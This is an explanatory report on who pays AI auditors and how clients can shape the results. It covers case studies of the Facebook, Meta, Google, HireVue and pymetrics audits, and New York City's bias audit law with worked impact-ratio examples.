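# Who Pays the AI Auditor: Client-Paid Audits, Certification and Evaluation in Practice

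## What can a company influence when it pays its own AI auditor?

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria. Others can rely on its conclusion, such as a hospital buying a diagnostic tool or a regulator watching a social media platform, but they seldom commission the audit. Usually the company being audited, called the auditee, picks the auditor and pays the bill. Listed companies also hire the accounting firms that audit their books, but under independence rules that most AI auditors do not face.

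The case for making AI companies pay for their audits is fairly strong. They know more than anyone else about the risks they create, they profit from the products, and otherwise taxpayers or users would have to pay. Even people who distrust the current market tend to accept this. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to fund outside checks through compulsory fees, but they object to letting those companies choose the auditor or influence the result. Today, companies that pay for their own audits also get this control, which causes much of the trouble.

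### Audit, evaluation, certification and advice

Bogen (2025) warned in *Assessing AI* that terms such as auditing, evaluation and assurance risked losing their meaning because so many people use them interchangeably.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, describes an audit as gathering relevant information and judging objectively how far the thing examined meets requirements set in advance. An evaluation is looser, in that it tests an AI model for particular capabilities or behaviours and can stop at a measurement. For example, a laboratory that finds a model completes 40 of 100 hacking exercises has done an evaluation. If the developer had promised to hold back any model that completed more than 30, an outsider who compares the score with that promise and reports a breach has done an audit, or at least the core of one.

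A certification body is a firm that audits organisations against a published standard and issues certificates to those that pass. A leading standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, covers an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for running its AI. It does not grade the behaviour of individual models. An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. Assurance is the general term for giving outsiders justified confidence in a claim.

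A consultant advises the client on how to improve, and nobody else has to believe the result. If the same firm also audits the client, its auditors may have to assess its consultants' work, which auditors call the self-review threat. European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality* sets out the customary remedy in certification, which is that if a related firm advised the client, the certification body waits at least two years before certifying the system.

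A lot of work called AI auditing would not pass as auditing in an older industry. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) compare it with aerospace, where external auditors follow a traceable process under a recognised standard. Those auditors test at the level of the claim, so a claim about a whole aircraft needs evidence about the whole aircraft. Davis, Martin and Moon note that what people call AI audits often lack independent oversight.

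### "Third-party" does not mean "paid by someone else"

Under ISO/IEC's definitions, an auditor can be paid by the company it audits and still count as a third party. ISO/IEC calls an activity third-party when whoever performs it is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user of the thing examined, regardless of who signed the contract. The label depends on control, so an outside consultant who carries out internal audits under the company's direction counts as first-party, while a certification body that bills the company counts as third-party. ISO/IEC (2015) classes all certification of management systems as third-party. Italy's accreditation body, ACCREDIA (2019), treats it as well known that certification bodies depend on their clients' fees and that this is a potential threat to impartiality.

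Some civil society groups define third-party audits more narrowly. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to commission and pay for yearly "independent audits". *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, a joint statement by AlgorithmWatch and the research group AI Forensics, calls these second-party audits and reserves "third-party" for auditors who have no contract with the platform. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) adopts the same definitions. ISO/IEC instead defines a second party as a buyer or user, or somebody acting for one. An accounting firm that audits a platform for a fee can therefore be a third party under ISO/IEC's definitions and a second party under AlgorithmWatch's.

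Ranking audits by how much control the auditee has is more informative than either label. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks self-review lowest, then review by a separate team in the same reporting line, then review by a separate organisation that the auditee pays, which describes most third-party algorithmic audits today. The top rank goes to an auditor that someone other than the auditee appoints and pays, and that has access rights it can enforce.

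### Where the client can shape the result

Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier companies, which build general-purpose AI models, largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret it. Clients in other AI audit markets control some of the same decisions.

The company first chooses its auditor, and this choice may matter most. Some auditors look for unexpected failures, while others work through a checklist. The company can read the proposals and hire the firm whose method is least likely to find problems, without asking anyone to be lenient. At worst, it replaces an auditor to get a better conclusion, which accountants call opinion shopping. Kalkar and colleagues point to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get the top rating for its securities from one agency would go to another.

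A company that sets the audit budget partly determines what the auditor can find, because the fee limits how much work the auditor does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates, very roughly, that a basic audit of a frontier developer could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more searching one $1 million or more. In a basic audit, the auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot expect to catch deliberate concealment. The company also has more influence if the auditor relies on it for a large share of income. Other fields treat this fee dependence as a formal concern when one client provides around 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues think auditors of frontier companies might struggle to stay below that level because there are so few such companies.

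An audit's scope is the set of systems, periods, criteria and questions it covers. A company can submit its model but leave out the product built around it, or submit one version and sell the next. A model-only scope will also look normal. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3 per cent targeted the full system. An audit with a narrow scope can be accurate, but readers are misled if they think it covered more than it did.

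The criteria deserve the same suspicion, especially when the client wrote them. An auditor who holds a company to its own policy can report only whether the company follows it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) calls for criteria precise enough to let the auditor reach an unambiguous opinion. This helps prevent vagueness, but a precise criterion can still be lax, such as one requiring only that fewer than one answer in ten be dangerous.

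An auditor's access to data and staff determines which failures it can notice. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators of frontier AI get only the access an ordinary user has. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) add in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluations have had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge from outside whether internal safeguards are good enough. Payment is not the only reason access can be poor. Kalkar and colleagues describe a case in which Michigan's Auditor General, a state office, asked the state's unemployment agency for data on an algorithmic system. The agency had not hired the auditor, but it relied on an outside software supplier for the data and failed to provide it completely or on time, which hurt the audit. Even evaluators who take no money from a company can be subject to access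 dependence, because if they need its goodwill to see its next model, they have a reason to keep that goodwill.

After testing, the client commonly reads a draft of the report, with good reason, since auditors make factual mistakes and companies have secrets to protect. But the client can also use this review to bargain over wording, for example to have a "serious gap" changed to an "area for improvement". Brundage and colleagues suggest documenting the company's objections and, where appropriate, including them in the final record, so that readers can see what the company asked for and how the auditor responded.

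Publication rights are the contract terms that set who may publish findings, when, and with whose approval. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators of frontier AI almost always work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that developers sometimes use evaluators without naming them. A client that controls publication can release flattering reports and withhold damaging ones, and outsiders may never learn how many it withheld.

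Last comes renewal. A client that disliked a finding does not have to complain about it. It can invite new bids.

### A lawful audit that misleads

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. No law requires an audit, but hospitals have asked for one. The company collects three bids, turns down the firm that wanted to read its complaint logs, and hires another for four weeks at a fixed fee. The company and the auditor agree to test the current English version, although a third of patients' questions arrive in Spanish. The auditor applies the company's own policy, under which an answer fails if it contradicts the medicine's official leaflet, and the chatbot passes if fewer than 1 per cent of its answers fail. The auditor gets a user account and interviews with two managers.

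The auditor asks 1,000 questions and finds six failures. It opens its draft report by noting that nobody tested the Spanish version. The company replies, correctly, that Spanish was out of scope, and the auditor moves the note to an annex. The contract keeps the full report confidential but lets the company publish a one-page summary once the auditor has confirmed its accuracy. Hospitals read in the summary that an independent auditor found, "within the agreed scope", that 99.4 per cent of answers agreed with official guidance. The company then asks the auditor to quote a price for next year's audit.

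Nobody has broken a law or published a wrong number. But if 8 per cent of the Spanish answers fail, the failure rate across all questions is two thirds of 0.6 per cent plus one third of 8 per cent, or about 3.1 per cent. That is five times the rate the summary implies and three times the company's own limit. Little of this came from the fee. If a regulator had paid the same auditor but left the company in charge of scope, access and publication, hospitals could have read the same summary. The payment may help explain why the auditor gave way over the annex.

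### Repeat business and its restraints

An auditor who hopes to win next year's contract has a reason to please the client this year, even if the fee does not depend on the result. This bias can be unconscious. Kalkar and colleagues note that financial ties and other commitments can affect what experts notice and which evidence they pursue. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) expect conflicts of interest to damage algorithm audits as they have damaged checks on companies' environmental and social claims. Auditors also have reasons to be careful. Their business depends heavily on their reputation, people who relied on a careless audit may be able to sue, and professional rules can bar them from holding shares in a client or selling it consulting. Each of these restraints has a weakness in AI. Reputation works only if outsiders can recognise bad work, and confidential contracts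 make that hard. Legislators can remove liability, and a US federal discussion draft of June 2026 would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Professional rules need somebody to enforce them, and bodies that could do this for AI auditors are only starting to appear. The case for a different payer is also less certain than critics sometimes suggest, since Brundage and colleagues found only limited evidence on the alternatives and declined to recommend one.

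### The markets compared

Client-paid checks on AI already exist in several markets with quite different rules. Some technology companies commission assessments of themselves even though no law requires it. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to get a bias audit, which compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups. DSA audits and ISO/IEC 42001 certification are two other such markets.

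Outside evaluation of frontier models is still mostly voluntary. The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), says its member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate". The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further by committing signatories to independent external evaluation. In Illinois, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois auditor must also be "financially independent" of frontier companies, but since the developer hires the auditor, this presumably still allows the developer to pay for the audit.

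| Market | Who requires it | Who selects | Who pays | Who publishes | Who supervises the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary company assessments | Nobody | The company | The company | The company, as far as it chooses | No dedicated body |
| New York City bias audits | City law | The employer or the tool's vendor | The employer or the vendor | The employer, as a summary of results | No dedicated body; the city enforces the law against employers |
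| DSA platform audits | EU law | The platform | The platform | The platform, with redactions | No dedicated body; the European Commission supervises the platforms |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Nobody by law; customers may ask for it | The company seeking the certificate | The same company | The certification body issues the certificate; the company advertises it | An accreditation body, if the certification body is accredited |
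| Frontier model evaluation | Mostly nobody; the EU code for its signatories; Illinois law for audits from 2028 | Usually the developer | The developer, philanthropists or governments | The developer, and the evaluator where the terms allow | No dedicated body; California will require AI auditors to register by 2029 |

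## What happened when technology companies commissioned assessments of themselves?

Between 2018 and 2023, Facebook, Google and two makers of hiring software, HireVue and pymetrics, voluntarily hired outsiders to assess them. No law set the scope of the assessments or required publication, so each company and its assessor decided both, sometimes under pressure from campaigners. If payment alone made assessors lenient, these cases ought to show it, because the clients were unusually free to set the terms.

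### Paid auditors who criticised Facebook

Facebook hired Laura Murphy, a former executive of the American Civil Liberties Union, for a civil rights audit in May 2018 (Ortutay, 2020, *Facebook civil rights audit finds 'serious setbacks' marred progress*). Civil rights organisations and some members of Congress had pressed for the audit. Murphy worked with Megan Cacace of Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm. They consulted more than 100 organisations, whose concerns included voter suppression, hate speech, advertising and algorithmic bias. The audit covered only the United States and the main Facebook app, not Instagram or WhatsApp. Facebook assigned three employees to manage the project full-time and more than 15 others to work on it part-time.

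When Murphy started, Facebook had not committed to publishing anything. It relented under pressure from advocates, and three public reports followed. The last, *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (2020), came out about four months before a presidential election. In it, Murphy and Cacace credit the company with real progress but attack its "vexing and heartbreaking decisions". Facebook had just left up three posts by President Trump that the auditors thought clearly broke its own rules, two by helping to suppress votes and one by spreading hateful or violent speech. They also objected to the exemption of politicians from fact-checking, and Murphy accused Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, of holding a "selective view of free expression".

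The harshest passages in Murphy and Cacace's audit of Facebook concern things anybody could see, such as Trump's posts and a speech Zuckerberg gave at Georgetown University. The auditors had much less evidence about Facebook's algorithms, because that evidence was inside the company. Facebook was trying out a tool called Fairness Flow, which checks whether a model's predictions are less accurate for some groups of people than for others. The auditors could not say whether this or any of the related pilots worked, partly because the pilots were new and partly because Facebook had not given them full access to the details. They recommended making such checks compulsory for every team that builds models.

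Facebook also commissioned critical work from BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which advises companies on human rights and sustainability. The first assessment, carried out between May and September 2018, covered Myanmar. A United Nations mission had found that the country's security forces committed serious crimes under international law, and had described how people used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority. In its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR disclosed that Facebook paid for the work and that BSR kept editorial control. Facebook published the report without redactions. In its own summary, *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), the company accepted that before 2018 it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

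A critic writing for Opinio Juris, in *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), called BSR's report on Facebook in Myanmar "anodyne". The critic argued that news outlets had treated the report as a confession, perhaps partly because of the note Facebook sent out with it, when the report itself gave a different picture. If so, Facebook sounded more contrite than BSR, its assessor. BSR also publicly praised Facebook's "impressive commitment to transparency" in a commentary excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre under the title *Our human rights impact assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*. Facebook deserves some credit for publishing an unredacted report, but outsiders might have preferred that the praise come from someone it was not paying.

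BSR's second assessment is harder to dismiss. Meta, which was called Facebook until October 2021, commissioned it to examine how the company had treated posts about the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. BSR found several kinds of harm to human rights, including to Palestinians' freedom of expression. Access Now, a digital rights group that had long accused Meta of censoring Palestinians, welcomed the findings, and one of its managers said campaigners now had "the receipts" to prove bias. In *Due Diligence on Israel and Palestine*, Meta drew attention to the areas where BSR had found "good practice".

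These reports disprove the claim that paid assessors are always lenient, but they can't show how often assessors are lenient, because the published cases are not a representative sample. Many companies never commission an audit. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, told The Markup for *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that potential clients most often turn the firm down on their lawyers' advice, because once an audit has found a problem that the company cannot fix, the company can no longer plead ignorance. Some other companies commission an assessment but don't publish it.

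### Four pages on India

Meta says it commissioned the law firm Foley Hoag in 2019 to examine human rights risks in India, its largest market. Campaigners wanted to know how much the company had helped hate speech spread. Foley Hoag interviewed more than 40 activists, journalists and others, according to a TIME article excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. In a January 2022 open letter published by APC, *Release of the Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in India*, a group of organisations complained that they were still waiting for the report.

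Meta never published the full assessment of India that it had commissioned from Foley Hoag. Its first annual human rights report, released in July 2022, instead included four pages on India that Meta had written itself. Meta described the risks listed there, including hatred that incites violence, as "caused by third parties", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta Platforms In India Found Exposed To Human Rights Risks*. Meta also wrote that it did not necessarily share the findings. Access Now objected, in a statement that the Centre carried that month, that the four pages omitted Foley Hoag's analysis, conclusions and recommendations and made no commitments about what Meta would do next. Human Rights Watch reported in *Meta and Hate Speech in India* (2022) that when it asked about the rest, Meta answered that it had no plans to publish anything more.

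Outsiders cannot tell from a summary written by the client whether Foley Hoag was lenient. The firm may have written something as severe as Murphy and Cacace did. Readers learn only what the client was willing to say, and the people who gave interviews cannot check whether or how their evidence was used.

Meta's reason for holding back was security. In August 2022 Access Now and other groups accepted that an assessment could reveal conduct that exposed Meta's staff to legal liability or government pressure, and asked the company to explain its concerns in more detail. Protecting employees is a good reason to remove names, and perhaps whole chapters, but a weaker one for withholding every recommendation, since at least some presumably concerned Meta's own rules and staffing.

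Two months after the India summary came out, BSR released its Israel and Palestine results in Arabic, English and Hebrew, as *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022) announced. Meta commissioned both assessments, so who chose the assessor can hardly explain the difference in what was published. One likely explanation is that the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, had recommended the Israel and Palestine review and had asked at the outset for the report and its conclusions to be public. Going back on that would have been embarrassing for Meta. For India, Meta could decide what to publish after it knew what the assessors had found.

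Google also kept open the choice of whether to publish, by not announcing its audit. Its parent company, Alphabet, hired the law firm WilmerHale in September 2021 for what WilmerHale's *Report On Google Civil Rights Audit* (2023) describes as a voluntary audit of Google's workforce, its products (including its use of AI) and its role in society. Nine months later the campaign group Color Of Change (2022) was still publicly calling for a racial equity audit of Google, apparently unaware that a similar audit was under way. The Washington Post revealed WilmerHale's work in March 2023. Within hours Google had posted the report at the bottom of its human rights web page "without fanfare", according to the extract in AllSides' *Google releases civil rights review, caving to years of pressure* (2023).

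WilmerHale's report criticized Google, but much more gently than Facebook's auditors had criticized Facebook. It advised Google, and YouTube especially, to review their policies on hate speech and harassment (Malay Mail, 2023), and recommended involving more native speakers in writing rules on election misinformation for different countries. A repost of the Post's story on Entireweb adds that WilmerHale had advised at least two technology companies on their sales to Google. The firm represented the sellers in those deals, so they are weaker evidence that it depended on Google than legal work for Google itself would be. The audit's secrecy matters more, because Google could have shelved a damaging report without anyone knowing it existed.

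### One HireVue product and one press release

HireVue, whose software scores recorded job interviews, published its auditor's report but still ended up in a dispute about what the auditor had said. AI researchers had criticized the company's use of facial analysis, and in spring 2020 it hired ORCAA to examine fairness and bias. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only one use, ready-made tests for graduates and other early-career applicants. ORCAA stated explicitly that this was not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's algorithms. For instance, it excluded the custom tests that HireVue builds around a client's measures of success, such as sales.

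ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a HireVue client, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants how the tests might fail them. ORCAA and HireVue then ranked these concerns, and ORCAA drew up a list of remedies. It did not examine the code or the training data. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told The Markup that the company had not limited ORCAA's access and that ORCAA had asked to concentrate on one use. O'Neil said she could not comment on the audit, so the only public explanation for its narrow scope comes from HireVue.

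A January 2021 HireVue press release quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" (HireVue 2021). The quotation was accurate, but several publications accused HireVue of presenting a narrow audit as a general clearance. HireVue replied that the release had specified which use the audit covered and that anyone could read the report. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* disputes that anyone could read it, noting that HireVue required a nondisclosure agreement for access.

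The critics have the better case on whether the audited use was representative. Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue and ORCAA had picked a "representative" use that overlapped heavily with the tests most candidates take. But ORCAA had written that the use was "not necessarily common or representative", because it had encouraged HireVue to choose a difficult one. Passing an audit of a difficult use might still be reassuring about easier ones, but Brookings judges that the audit skipped the kinds of model most likely to produce biased results.

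### How Northeastern University took pymetrics' money

In summer 2020, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues at Northeastern University audited pymetrics, a company that had job applicants play computer games and compared their play with that of the employer's best staff. Pymetrics paid $104,465 for the audit. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, the researchers write that they knew taking the money would raise doubts about their objectivity. They took it because they feared that an unpaid audit would set a precedent under which only people with other funding could do such work, and graduate students would do much of it without pay.

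The Northeastern University team that audited pymetrics tried to limit the influence of the company's money through the contract, which the team put online. Pymetrics paid the university through a research grant, and the team received all of it before giving the company any findings. The contract made this order likely but didn't guarantee it, since the last instalment was due within 30 days of the project's end and the final report within 60. The university had the final say over the content of every report. Pymetrics could read a draft 30 days before publication and ask the university to remove trade secrets, but it could not edit anything else. If the draft described a problem, pymetrics could start fixing it and have the report mention the fix. It could share the final report only whole and unaltered. HireVue's dispute might have gone differently under terms like these, because outsiders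 could at least have heard from the auditor.

One clause protected the client rather than the independence of the audit. Christo Wilson, who led the team, explains in *Algorithm Audits* that he had to promise not to take a job with any competitor of pymetrics. That keeps the company's secrets from rivals, but a promise not to take a job with pymetrics itself would have done more for independence.

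The audit tested whether pymetrics kept its promise to satisfy the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US regulators use to spot discrimination in hiring. The rule uses the impact ratio, which is one demographic group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. A ratio below 0.8 counts as a warning. If 75 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women pass, the ratio for women is 0.70 / 0.75, or about 0.93. Wilson and colleagues read the source code behind seven recent client projects, had the full data for one of them, and did not tell pymetrics in advance which tests they would run.

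The auditors first checked that the code calculated the ratio correctly and that no model used race or sex as an input. They then acted as a dishonest employer, feeding in manipulated staff data to see whether a biased model could pass the checks, and none did. They also found that nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics employee from uploading a model without testing it for bias. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second employee's review, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

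The auditors' most searching test examined how pymetrics handled missing data. When an applicant skipped a game, pymetrics filled in the median score of all players, and the auditors found that some racial groups had significantly more gaps than others. The median scores could have hidden a bias, so the auditors filled the gaps using several other methods and recalculated the ratios. The model still passed at the cut-offs pymetrics normally used, and pymetrics passed the audit with qualifications.

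Wilson and colleagues had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule, and they did not examine whether the games predict job performance. They also agreed not to test combinations of race and sex, where a tool can violate the rule even if it satisfies it for race and sex separately. Suppose, with equal numbers in each group, that a tool passes 60 per cent of white men, 50 per cent of white women, 50 per cent of Black men and 40 per cent of Black women. Men then pass at 55 per cent and women at 45, a ratio of 0.82, and the figures for white and Black applicants are the same. The tool satisfies the rule on both sex and race, but the ratio between Black women and white men is 40 / 60, or 0.67. Pymetrics had shown interest in looking at combinations, but the parties left them out because regulators did not recognise such groups, and choosing a less accurate model for their sake could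 have led to lawsuits.

There are other reasons for caution. Pymetrics drew the random sample of projects itself, and the auditors assumed it did so in good faith. They did watch an employee build and deploy a model to confirm that the code matched. Brookings notes that the auditors did not publish bias figures for the finished models. Four of the academic paper's eight authors are pymetrics employees, including the chief executive. Wilson and colleagues state that the company did not alter the audit's methods or results, and Northeastern's team alone wrote the separate final report.

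Brookings still considers Northeastern's audit much more thorough than ORCAA's, and finds it relevant that the Northeastern academics had other income while ORCAA depends on its clients. This may well partly explain the difference, but it is hard to know from two cases, because the teams also differed in method and in the access they used, and the academics hoped to set an example for others. Both teams were paid by their clients and reached favourable conclusions, but Northeastern's is easier to believe because outsiders can see what the team tested and on what terms.

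### What the companies did next

Publishing an audit does not oblige a company to act on it. When Facebook's auditors published their last report, the company had not reversed its decisions on Trump's posts. It had broadened its rules against voter suppression at the auditors' urging, and it promised to hire a vice-president for civil rights. It also agreed to add civil rights questions, which the auditors helped to write, to some of its product reviews, though all but one of those reviews were voluntary. A legal settlement led to one of the biggest changes the auditors listed. To settle several discrimination lawsuits, Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or zip code, and it let the plaintiffs test the advertising system themselves.

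The auditors then became advisers to Facebook. Relman Colfax was helping to develop civil rights training for its staff, and both Murphy and Cacace agreed to continue consulting for the company. Relman Colfax (2020) describes the audit as part of its "civil rights counseling practice". If the auditors had audited Facebook again, they would have faced a self-review threat over the training and anything else they had advised on. The prospect of further work might also have softened their final report, but the report shows little sign of this.

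Meta has reported several times on its progress with BSR's 21 recommendations about Israel and Palestine. According to Meta (2024), by September 2023 it had completed nine, was still working on ten and had rejected or dropped two. It was still publishing updates in December 2025 (Meta, 2025). Outsiders cannot make a similar count for the India assessment because they do not know what Foley Hoag recommended. But the figures for BSR's recommendations come from Meta itself. ORCAA acknowledged the same weakness in its work on HireVue, writing that it had accepted the company's word on which remedies were in place.

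Not all of the remedies HireVue listed began with the audit. HireVue announced the audit and its decision to drop facial analysis in the same post (Zuloaga 2021, *Industry leadership*), but it had started removing facial features from its models before ORCAA arrived. The audit did lead to another remedy. HireVue's software set aside about 5 per cent of video answers for a human to score, and an analysis prompted by the audit found that this share differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority applicants gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue then began scoring short answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in human review but did not necessarily make the scores fairer.

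In January 2023 HireVue hired another firm, DCI Consulting Group, to audit its algorithms across several job levels and uses, including for combinations of race and gender (HireVue, 2023). This time HireVue was following the proposed rules for New York City's new bias audit law.

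## How does New York City's law let employers choose and limit their bias audits?

When HireVue hired ORCAA in 2020, the two firms could agree on any audit they liked. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The law and its rules prescribe the calculations in some detail, but the employer still decides whether the law covers its software, who audits it and, within limits, which data the auditor uses.

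### Which tools count

The definition in the New York City Administrative Code (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening people for a job or a promotion in the city.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined those words narrowly. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

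Suppose two employers buy the same software for scoring CVs, and both also consider a recruiter's rating and years of experience. The first gives the score 40 per cent of the weight and the other two factors 30 per cent each, so it needs an audit. The second weights all three equally and needs no audit as long as the score never overrules the other factors. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, points out that an applicant could meet the same tool at two employers and have the protection of an audit at only one.

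An employer that decides its tool falls outside the law doesn't have to tell anyone, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge the decision. An audit may not settle the matter either. In its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026) for Eightfold AI, whose software interviews applicants, the auditing firm BABL AI says it makes no finding on whether the law covers the tool.

According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law applies only to jobs based at least part-time in a New York City office and to remote jobs associated with one. Software that searches CV databases or invites people to apply is exempt, because those people have not yet applied for a specific position.

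### What a covered employer must do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires the employer to post a summary of the latest audit on its website before using the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) requires the summary to include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's results, the number of people whose race or sex was unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. The employer can link to a summary on another website and can keep the full audit report private.

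The employer must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days before using the tool, that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The law requires the notice to let applicants request an alternative selection process, but under DCWP's rules the employer does not have to provide one.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and any others on the same day, and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, but adds that the law is unclear on whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job advert. These penalties are for a missing audit or notice. DCWP refers discrimination complaints about a tool to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

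### Who counts as an independent auditor

DCWP's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment on all issues within the scope" of the audit. An auditor is not independent if it:

- is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
- has an employment relationship, at any point during the audit, with the tool's vendor or with an employer or employment agency that uses or wants to use the tool; or
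- has, at any point during the audit, a direct financial interest or a material indirect financial interest in that vendor, employer or agency.

An audit fee fits none of these descriptions. An outside auditor is a contractor rather than an employee, and being owed a fee is different from having a stake in the client's business, as a shareholder does. DCWP evidently reads its rules this way, since it tells vendors that they may have an independent auditor examine their tools. A fee that depended on a favourable result would be hard to reconcile with "impartial judgment", but the rules do not mention such fees.

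The definition permanently bars anyone who helped develop a hiring tool from auditing it, which is stricter than the two-year wait customary in certification. The limits on employment and financial interests are much looser because they apply only during the audit, so an auditor could take a job with the vendor the week after finishing. The rules also don't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, and they allow an auditor to sell the client consulting unrelated to the tool.

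DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, so any stricter standard is up to the auditor. BABL AI states in its Eightfold report that it follows the definition of independence in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law on company accounts and their auditors, and that payment "is unrelated to the decision rendered". An employer can hire a firm that makes no such commitment, and can choose either an auditor with long experience of discrimination statistics or one that only fills in the required tables. JD Supra's *NYC Local Law 144* warns that a sound analysis involves questions the law's text does not address, such as sample sizes and how to combine data from different employers.

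### Who pays

The law makes employers responsible for having an audit but does not specify who pays for it. Most employers lease their tools, according to *Null Compliance*, so it is often simpler for the vendor to commission one audit and share it with its customers. BABL AI addressed its report on the interviewing software to Eightfold, which presumably paid for the audit.

Several employers have posted audits that BABL AI prepared for their vendors. NetApp, a data storage company, posted BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), which covers Eightfold's software for matching people to jobs. Its label shows that Eightfold intended it for a whole class of clients. Jump Trading, a trading firm, posted a later Eightfold audit, BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025). Standard Chartered, a bank, posted a 2025 BABL AI summary for Harver, which sells a soft-skills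 test.

DCWP's notice allows several employers to rely on the same audit if each gives the auditor any data it has from its own use of the tool. *Null Compliance* argues instead that each employer must publish its own report, but the department wrote the rules, so its reading is probably more authoritative. Sharing an audit is still risky for an employer that doesn't check it. After a critical review by the State Comptroller, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) advised employers not to assume that a vendor's audit complies.

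A vendor that commissions the audit may also do the testing. Eightfold itself ran the bias tests on its interviewing software. The auditor, BABL AI, then inspected documents and samples of the data, interviewed staff and watched some of the analysis.

### Calculating the impact ratio

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the same impact ratio that Northeastern's team used for pymetrics:

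**Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group**

The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and, unlike Northeastern's team, for combinations of them, such as Black women.

The result depends heavily on whose applicants go into the calculation. Suppose employers A and B use the same tool:

| Data | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
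|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 80 of 200 (40%) | 45 of 150 (30%) | 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 |
| Employer B | 320 of 800 (40%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 0.40 / 0.40 = 1.00 |
| Pooled | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 365 of 950 (38.4%) | 0.384 / 0.40 = 0.96 |

Employer A's own ratio is below 0.8, the usual warning sign of discrimination, but the pooled ratio looks excellent. Even if employer A had rejected all 150 women, the pooled ratio would still have been 0.84, because employer B has so many more applicants.

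Many tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group scoring above the median for the whole sample. The scoring rate can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and nine of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.11.

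Auditors do not always use the city's definition of a scoring rate. In its report on Eightfold's interviewing software, BABL AI counts applicants who score at or above the median, and gives scoring rates of about 75 per cent for both men and women. Those rates would be impossible under DCWP's definition, which counts only applicants who score above the median, because no more than half of a sample can do so. Counting applicants tied at the median as high scorers can push the impact ratio towards 1.

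### When employers can use other people's data

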